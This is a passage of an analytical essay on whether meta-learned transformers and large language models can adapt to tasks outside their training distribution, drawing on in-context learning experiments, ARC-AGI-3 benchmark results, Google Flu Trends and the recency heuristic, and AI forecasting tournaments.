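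Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps to separate real from apparent novelty. Language models can classify sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative, which looks like learning a new task. To imitate this, the researchers had a transformer compute a linear function, round the result and attach an arbitrary symbol to it. The symbols differed between sequences, but the prompt always included examples of them. A transformer trained on about 1,900 ways of assigning symbols could handle symbols it had never seen as labels, but those trained on about 100 or 900 could not. The wider training no longer helped when a quadratic function replaced the linear one. The network had learned to look up unfamiliar labels in the prompt, but it still needed a familiar function to determine which examples were alike.

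### New weights or new functions?

Perhaps networks can learn new parameters but not new classes of function, which would reconcile these experiments. Goddard and colleagues' main tests all used linear functions with new weights, while the failures that Wang and colleagues found involved different functions. Wang and colleagues make roughly the same distinction.

The line isn't in quite the right place, however, because transformers can also fail when only the weights are new. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weights were at right angles to those of all the training tasks. A cap contains tasks that point partly in every direction, so a network trained on it has to learn to use every input. If every training task gave the tenth input a weight of zero, using that input wouldn't help the network during training,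 and we couldn't expect the network to start using it when a new task required it.

However, a network does not necessarily fail on a task that had zero weight in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer trained on diverse tasks can have negligible error on a task with zero density under the training distribution.

Whether a task counts as a new class also depends partly on how it is described. Subtracting one ReLU unit from another can reproduce any linear function exactly, so for a network trained on ReLU functions, a linear function is only a new choice of parameters. Even within one class, the measure of novelty depends on how the functions are written. When Goddard and colleagues trained on small ReLU networks with 12 parameters, the change came at about 60° if they drew all 12 from one sphere and at about 135° if they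 drew each layer's parameters from a separate sphere.

A better criterion is whether the *procedure* the network learned can fit the new task. Least squares can fit any linear function, wherever its weights lie on the sphere, but no choice of weights will make it fit a cubic function well. This criterion explains both the successes and the failures, including the success of the ReLU specialist, whose more flexible procedure could approximate all four new kinds of function. By this criterion, a network can handle some tasks outside the support of its training distribution, but not everything its architecture could in principle compute.

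The criterion has a practical weakness, because often the only way to learn which procedure a network uses is to test it on tasks it was not trained for. The procedure may also depend on the inputs. Goddard and colleagues mention earlier work by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed but the functions did not. They suspect that the training inputs in that work were not varied enough. In their own test, more varied inputs eventually helped, though the change was less clear than it was with more varied tasks.

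### Many tasks from a few practised steps

Networks can also perform new tasks by combining familiar steps. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how many training tasks this takes. If each task is a sequence of T steps, and each step is one of D operations, there can be up to D^T tasks.

The main example is *parity*. Each task has a few secret positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s. With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. Transformers given only inputs and final answers did barely better than chance on tasks held out from training, no matter how many of the other tasks they had trained on. When the examples also gave the running result after each secret bit, accuracy on the held-out tasks became almost perfect as the number of training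 tasks grew.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that D · ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks can be enough to learn all D^T tasks. If each operation is equally likely at each step, the chance that a particular operation never appears at a particular step in that many tasks is at most 1/(100DT). There are D · T combinations of operation and step, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most 1%. A learner that has seen every operation at every step can identify a new task one step at a time. The proof also assumes enough examples to tell the operations apart and unlimited data for each training task.

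Real transformers came close to this figure. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, the formula gives about 139 tasks, and training on 122 was enough for more than 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, of which there were over 6,000. An ideal predictor for the 122 training tasks alone would have given all the others zero weight. The same approach worked for chains of arithmetic operations, where a few hundred training tasks covered more than 33 million. It also worked for chains of translations between languages, but there the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the chain's length, perhaps because errors accumulated from step to step.

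Abedsoltan and colleagues show that these results depend on sampling the training tasks at random. They used ten bits and three secret positions, which makes 120 tasks. When they left out every task that combined positions 4 and 6, the network still reached 96.2% accuracy on the missing tasks. When they left out every task with position 5 as its second secret position, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing, even though the network had trained on the other 100. It had used position 5 in other tasks but never at that step, a gap that a count of training tasks would not have revealed.

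### What breadth costs

A network that can solve tasks everywhere on the sphere learns the tasks it will meet most often more slowly than a network specialised for them. In the noise-free experiment with ten inputs, a predictor that always uses the weights at the centre of a 15° cap has an error of at most 0.07 on tasks from that cap, before seeing any examples. Ordinary least squares, which picks the smallest weights that fit, still has an average error of 0.5 after five examples and 0.1 after nine, and becomes exact at the tenth. Goddard and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. Specialists beat least squares with few examples, but the specialist for the 15° cap did worse than least squares with many.

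The paper's introduction describes the specialists as outperforming "optimal Bayesian solutions" on small numbers of examples, but the paper compares them with least squares. No predictor can do better, on average over a task distribution, than the Bayesian solution that is optimal for that distribution.

Breadth can even increase the error on unusual tasks. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear functions, for any bell-curve distributions of training and test tasks. Part of the error depends on whether the test tasks vary most in the same directions as the training tasks did. Roughly, they measure this by dividing the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averaging the results.

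Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. The network's error score is 1 on test tasks with the same variances, 0.67 when all the variance (2 in total) is in the higher-variance direction, and 2 when it is all in the lower-variance direction. The network therefore makes smaller errors on tasks concentrated in the direction it learned best than on tasks from its training distribution.

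When the test tasks emphasised weak directions, the error could rise as the number of different training tasks grew. This is probably because the network learns more accurately from more tasks which directions usually matter, so it relies more on a pattern that the test tasks break. The full measure, which also allows for limited data and noise, predicted the order of errors in a small conventional transformer with a rank correlation of 0.99.

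Letey and colleagues also found that training on the test distribution isn't always best. With few training tasks, it can be better to concentrate them on the strongest directions more than the test distribution does, because the network then learns a few directions well instead of many badly. This benefit fades as the number of tasks increases, and too much concentration does harm. The relocation argument concerns the distribution that minimises the loss when training data are unlimited. When data are limited, even a perfectly stable task distribution isn't necessarily the best one to train on.

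Azizian and Hasan found a similar trade-off for heavy-tailed distributions. They trained transformers on linear functions with weights from either a bell curve or a heavier-tailed distribution of the same variance, and then shifted the test tasks away from the centre. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, training on the bell curve worked better for small shifts, and training on the heavier tails worked better for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavier tails lost their advantage. The number of tasks also mattered more when past values influenced later ones for longer. In one set of random processes with long memory, cutting the training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, while in processes with shorter memory it made hardly any difference.

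Some robustness comes without a trade-off. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the error of a trained transformer on tasks from a changed distribution. If the true outputs, apart from noise, lie between −R and R, the expected squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable is at most

4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2B

Here B is the ideal predictor's average error on the new tasks, and E is how far the transformer falls short of the ideal predictor on the training distribution. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new distribution produces some tasks than the old one did. χ² appears only in the first term, which better training can make as small as one likes.

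How much training this takes depends on the shift. If all the new tasks are of a kind that made up one in 1,000 training tasks, χ² + 1 is 1,000. With R = 1, a shortfall of 0.001 makes the first term 4, the largest possible error, and a shortfall of 0.000001 reduces it to 0.13. If any of the new tasks lie outside the support of the training distribution, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. Ma and colleagues therefore proved robustness to changes in how common the tasks are, for networks close enough to the ideal. Their theorem neither predicts nor rules out the kind of success that Goddard and colleagues observed.

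Researchers can also adjust a network after training. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, change one number, the *attention temperature* τ, which controls how sharply a transformer's attention concentrates on some parts of its input. In their simplified model, the error on a new distribution has the form a/τ² − b/τ + c, so it is lowest at τ = 2a/b. Using this temperature can bring the network close to the ideal predictor after some shifts. But a and b depend on the new inputs, tasks and noise, so choosing the best temperature requires some knowledge of the shift.

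### Do larger networks behave the same way?

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also found a shift from memorising to generalising in small networks. Each task was a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, and the transformers were trained on between 8 and 1,024 of these tables. Throughout a million training steps, their behaviour always resembled one of four simple predictors, two that memorise the training tables and two that generalise. The networks' attention patterns supported this classification.

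*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on more varied tasks again did well on new tasks while departing from the ideal predictor for their training tasks. This happened at every width tested, but wider networks needed more tasks before it did. A plausible explanation is that a wider network can store more tasks, and so can stay close to the ideal predictor for them as their number grows. If that also holds at much larger sizes, scale alone would make a network behave more like the ideal predictor for its training tasks, with the same limitation to those tasks, and only a wider range of training tasks would counteract this. Language models grow in both size and range of training tasks at once, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from these experiments.

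Wang and colleagues directly tested Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model that is small by current standards. They made up a rule that gives each word one of ten labels, using a random linear function of the model's internal representation of the word. Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, however many examples the prompt contained. It did much better when the prompt already included the same word with its label, so that it only had to find the label. The rule was learnable, since a smaller transformer trained from scratch on such rules could apply new ones.

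In another test, the prompt's examples showed simple questions, such as what a word's opposite is, with the answers spelled backwards. Llama tended to spell the word in the question backwards instead. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the more common task, since text contains more reversed words than reversed answers. The result fits that explanation, but the intended task also has an extra step, so the model may have failed because the task was harder, not because it was rarer.

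## Large models on unfamiliar and unstable problems

Unlike the small transformers in those experiments, a large language model has no known list of training tasks. It learns from trillions of words of text, which developers rarely disclose, and then gets further training on tasks they don't describe. This makes it harder to test, on the models people use, whether meta-learning only moves the stable-world assumption to the task distribution.

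### What "outside the distribution" means for a language model

In the example of the mints, a coin's weight is either positive or zero. A language model gives every possible next piece of text at least a tiny probability, so no finite text is impossible for it, and the difference between improbable and excluded tasks is a matter of degree. If a task is improbable enough, the log(1/*w*) limit is too loose to be useful.

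Whether a task is new also depends on how specifically we describe it. A video game written last week is new, but it may use a very old idea, such as pushing a block onto a matching square.

The worst difficulty is that the relocation argument can become circular. If a model solves a strange problem, a sceptic can say that the training data must have contained something like it, and if the model fails, that the problem was outside the distribution. Used this way, the argument cannot be refuted and predicts nothing. To avoid this, someone has to state how unfamiliar the problem is before the model attempts it.

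In practice, testers rely on keeping problems secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a puzzle competition, explains that the organisers accept record scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce the risk that a model has trained on them. The individual puzzles are therefore likely to be new to the model, but secrecy can't ensure that the *kind* of puzzle is new, because companies can make thousands of similar ones from the published examples.

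### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises that competition, released the most direct test of unfamiliar problems in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the games draw only on "core knowledge" and test whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns".

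People can solve all the games. The score reflects efficiency as well as success, so a model that takes unnecessary actions before winning gets less credit. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

ARC Prize (2026) announced a score of 0.26% for frontier AI at launch, and the April revision of the paper listed a best score of 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly.

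| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Common interface |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Common interface |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Common interface |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Common interface |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's own features |

The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The last two rows differ in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's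 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

Several models have since scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above that model's score on the standard harness, so the November figures shouldn't be compared with 62.7% either.

The harnesses differ mostly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, scored about three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. So some of the early failures were ones any learner would have when the evidence exceeds its memory, and they don't show that the games lay outside the task distribution. But three times 7.8% is only about 23%, so memory probably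 explains only part of the gap to Astra.

### Two readings of the rise

On the favourable reading, Astra did what meta-learning promises. It worked out the rules of unpublished games from what happened on the screen, while its weights stayed fixed. With the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. To keep track of objects, rules and plans, it also invented a compact notation for each game, which a system that could only repeat familiar games would not need.

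The unfavourable reading is that the scores don't show a single frozen adapter coping with change. The games stayed the same between March and September, and all the improvement under the common interface came from replacing one set of weights with another. In the terms used for the coin networks, the slow learner adapted to the new kind of problem, and the developers chose what it learned from.

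Opus 4.6 came closest to being such an adapter. Anthropic finished it before the format was public, and it scored 0.50%. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed afterwards, so the company may have been able to train it on similar puzzles and reward exploration. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and the earlier Claude Fable 5, so its lead on ARC-AGI-3 may be partly due to the format.

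Skill at one format doesn't guarantee skill at another. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the foundation's previous puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, which show all their information at once, but scored 7.8% on the games. In November the small model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the oldest puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 2.55% on the games. A hand-built harness can be just as narrow. In a test described by The Decoder, Opus 4.6 with such a harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

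Both readings seem right to me as far as they go, but they answer different questions.

Astra can learn a new game of this general kind from the game itself, which its predecessors could not do. Its performance on a format as new to it as ARC-AGI-3 was to Opus 4.6 is unknown. To find out, researchers would need to keep the same model and give it tests designed after its release.

The games also test only part of the stable-world principle. ARC Prize describes their mechanics as deterministic and closed-ended, so each game is new to the player but its rules stay the same throughout. Perfect scores on such games may not carry over to messier work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports user complaints that the model paused during long tasks to ask odd questions and repeated steps in loops, though these are anecdotes.

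### Google Flu Trends against a single number

Gigerenzer's own test concerns a world that does change. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with the *recency heuristic*, which uses one number, the share of doctor visits related to flu in the most recent week, as its prediction for this week.

The comparison ran from March 2007 to August 2015, and the one-number rule was more accurate than Google's system. A chart in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* shows the rule's predictions as virtually identical to the true values. Google updated its system three times in that period, first after it missed swine flu, and shut it down in 2015.

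The rule's error each week is the change in flu since the week before. The rule can't predict an outbreak, but it is never more than one report behind. If the share of visits goes from 2% to 4% to 8% over three weeks, it predicts 2% for the second week and 4% for the third, half the true figure each time. Google's system could be wrong in the same direction for months, because nothing in its design forced its estimates back to the reported figures.

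This advantage has less to do with simplicity than it appears, because the rule receives the latest official figure every week, while Google's system estimated flu from searches. Jennifer Castle, an economist at Oxford, argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that the original paper confuses simplicity with adaptability. A fixed forecast of 2% would be even simpler than the rule but would never adapt. A complex model that also used last week's figure could adapt as fast as the rule does. The flu comparison is good evidence against relying on an old relationship without correcting the model, but much weaker evidence against complex models in general.

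### What a simple rule takes for granted

The recency heuristic also assumes stability, and for a simple kind of series one can state the assumption exactly. Suppose a series varies around a fixed average, and the correlation between one week and the next is *c*. In units of the series' variance, the heuristic's average squared error is 2(1 − *c*), while always predicting the long-run average has an error of 1. The heuristic is therefore better only if *c* is above one half.

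At a correlation of 0.9, the rule of repeating the latest value has an error of 0.2. The best possible forecast from that value has an error of 0.19, so there is little room for improvement. At a correlation of zero, the rule's error is 2, twice that of ignoring the latest value. The rule suits weekly flu figures because epidemics take weeks to grow and fade, but it would be a poor way to predict January's flu level in July.

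In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues introduce a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic, which expects the latest trend to continue. After values of 4% and 8%, it would predict 12%. That is better than the first rule's prediction of 8% while an outbreak is growing, but worse once it has peaked. The forecaster has to choose between the two rules based on what they think flu will do.

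Gigerenzer's general defence of simple rules is statistical. He and Henry Brighton set it out in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), using a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far off the average prediction would be across many different training samples. *Variance* is how much the predictions would differ from sample to sample. A flexible model can have little bias, but it has to estimate more from the data, which raises its variance. A rule that ignores most of the data has some bias but much less variance, so its total error can be lower.

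The narrow mint, whose coins have probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, is an extreme example. After ten tosses, the observed frequency of heads is an unbiased estimate of a coin's probability of heads, but its squared error averages about 0.025. Always answering 1/2 ignores the tosses and has an average squared error of 0.0033. For a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads, the observed frequency is more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.009 compared with 0.16 for the fixed answer.

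The simple rule wins on coins from the mint it suits and loses on coins from elsewhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton also hold that a heuristic is only as good as its fit to the environment. The charge against meta-learning therefore applies to simple rules as well. If people tend to rely on recent events because doing so helped their ancestors, then the slow learning happened through evolution, and the rule's success depends on whether today's problems resemble the ones that shaped it.

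The formula also explains less about change than about small samples, because in its usual form it assumes that the sample and the data to be predicted come from the same process. With more than 74 tosses, the observed frequency is more accurate than the fixed answer, even for the narrow mint's coins. A model already trained on many related problems starts with most of its variance removed, as Baxter's theory predicts. The case for ignoring data is therefore weaker for such a model than for one fitted to a few years of flu data.

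Gigerenzer's comparison still shows a difference, but only one of degree. The recency heuristic works only if one week resembles the next, while Google Flu Trends needed the relationship between searches and illness to last for years.

### Models trained on many series

*Time-series foundation models*, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, are the closest large counterpart to the coin networks. Their developers train them on very large collections of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use. A trained model takes the recent values of a new series and predicts the next ones without changing its weights.

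A large forecasting model takes last week's figure as input, so it doesn't share the main weakness of Google Flu Trends. It can also learn from its training series when to repeat the latest value and when to expect a season or a trend. In principle, it can therefore do at least as well as the recency heuristic. Verma and colleagues' results on data streams partly support this for tabular models.

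Old data are an unreliable test of these models. Suppose a developer holds back one country's flu figures for 2009 but trains the model on those of its neighbours. The training data then include the arrival of swine flu, which a forecaster in early 2009 couldn't have known about. Removing every copy of the test series doesn't solve this, because a large shock also shows up in thousands of other series. The cleanest test is to forecast events that haven't happened yet.

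### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, entrants give probabilities for questions such as whether an American state will restrict the building of data centres by a certain date, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Metaculus (2026), which runs some of the best-known tournaments, said in February that people were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

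In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which suggested that AI had matched *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records. That analysis used ForecastBench, a continually renewed set of questions.

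A single Cup is weak evidence about who forecasts better. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It also explains that "parity" on ForecastBench means a difference too small to detect statistically. Still, the author wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and no longer thinks so.

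These results count against Gigerenzer's advice to keep complex algorithms away from uncertain events. Elections and new laws are hardly stable situations in his sense, and AI systems now forecast them about as well as the best people do. But the results don't settle how complex algorithms compare with simple rules, because the Cup ranks AI against people. A more relevant comparison would be with a rule that always forecasts no change before the deadline.

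The questions also remove part of the uncertainty. Whoever writes a question lists the possible outcomes and decides how to judge them, which turns a piece of a large world into a small one. Nobody in 2006 would have written a question about how a swine flu pandemic starting in the spring of 2009 would affect Google searches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies another gap. Conditional questions are about how one event would affect another, such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash. AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

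These systems succeed in a way that fits the relocation argument rather well. According to Telling the Future, their great advantage is being able to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, which is useful only while those frequencies last. Their developers also give them snapshots of old news, have them forecast events whose outcomes are already known, and change the instructions until the forecasts improve. The past questions serve as training tasks, and the developers assume that next season's questions will be similar. The systems' other advantage is that they read the latest news, so, like the recency heuristic, they are seldom far behind events.

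### Retraining and updating the weights

The relocation argument is about an adapter whose weights are frozen after meta-training. Real systems are usually retrained before long, on a task distribution that includes recent data and so covers tasks that used to be new. ARC Prize lists results for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. At that pace, a model may be out of use before the world has changed much.

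Weights can also change while a system works on a task. In *test-time training*, a system adjusts its weights to fit the few solved examples that come with a puzzle, then answers. It may discard the adjusted weights before the next puzzle. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize gave awards to a system that trained on a single puzzle at a time, with no earlier training, and to one whose developers further trained a language model on records of its own searches for solutions.

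Adjusting a network's weights can remove limits that no prompt can. If a network has learned to behave like the ideal predictor for the narrow mint, a program that keeps adjusting its weights on a coin of bias 0.9 can raise the forecast above the old limit of 0.6, because the adjustment doesn't depend on the old list of coins.

The adjustment also relies on assumptions, mainly about how fast it should be. The simplest version moves its estimate of the coin's bias a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a fraction of one tenth, the estimate makes up half of any sudden change within 7 tosses, but on an unchanging 0.9 coin it keeps fluctuating, with a typical error of 0.07. With a fraction of one thousandth, the typical error falls to 0.007, but making up half of a change takes about 690 tosses. Whoever sets the fraction has to guess how often the world changes, as does the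 designer of a predictor for switching coins.

Retraining also requires someone to decide when the old model is no longer good enough. Waiting for its losses to rise is an obvious policy that can fail completely. The narrow mint's predictor loses about 0.99 bits per toss on its own coins, because they are nearly fair. On a coin of bias 0.9, it loses only 0.80, because heads come up so often that even a forecast of 0.6 gives a lower loss. The policy would not trigger retraining, even though the predictor is now doing far worse than it could.

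Running a second predictor alongside the narrow one works better. After 100 tosses of the 0.9 coin, Laplace's rule would typically be more than 30 bits ahead, which is overwhelming evidence that the narrow predictor no longer suits the supply of coins. But this comparison works only if the second predictor can handle the new coins, so its designer has to allow for them in advance.

In most cases, people make the decision. Google's engineers updated their flu system after it visibly failed, and within months of ARC-AGI-3's publication, AI developers had models that could play its games. A person who notices a failure and collects new data can add a kind of task that no part of the old system covered, which moves the regress of levels from the model to an organisation. The organisation can still keep up only if changes last longer than it takes to respond. The recency heuristic updates with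 every weekly report, but a new model takes weeks or months, and an outbreak may be over by then.
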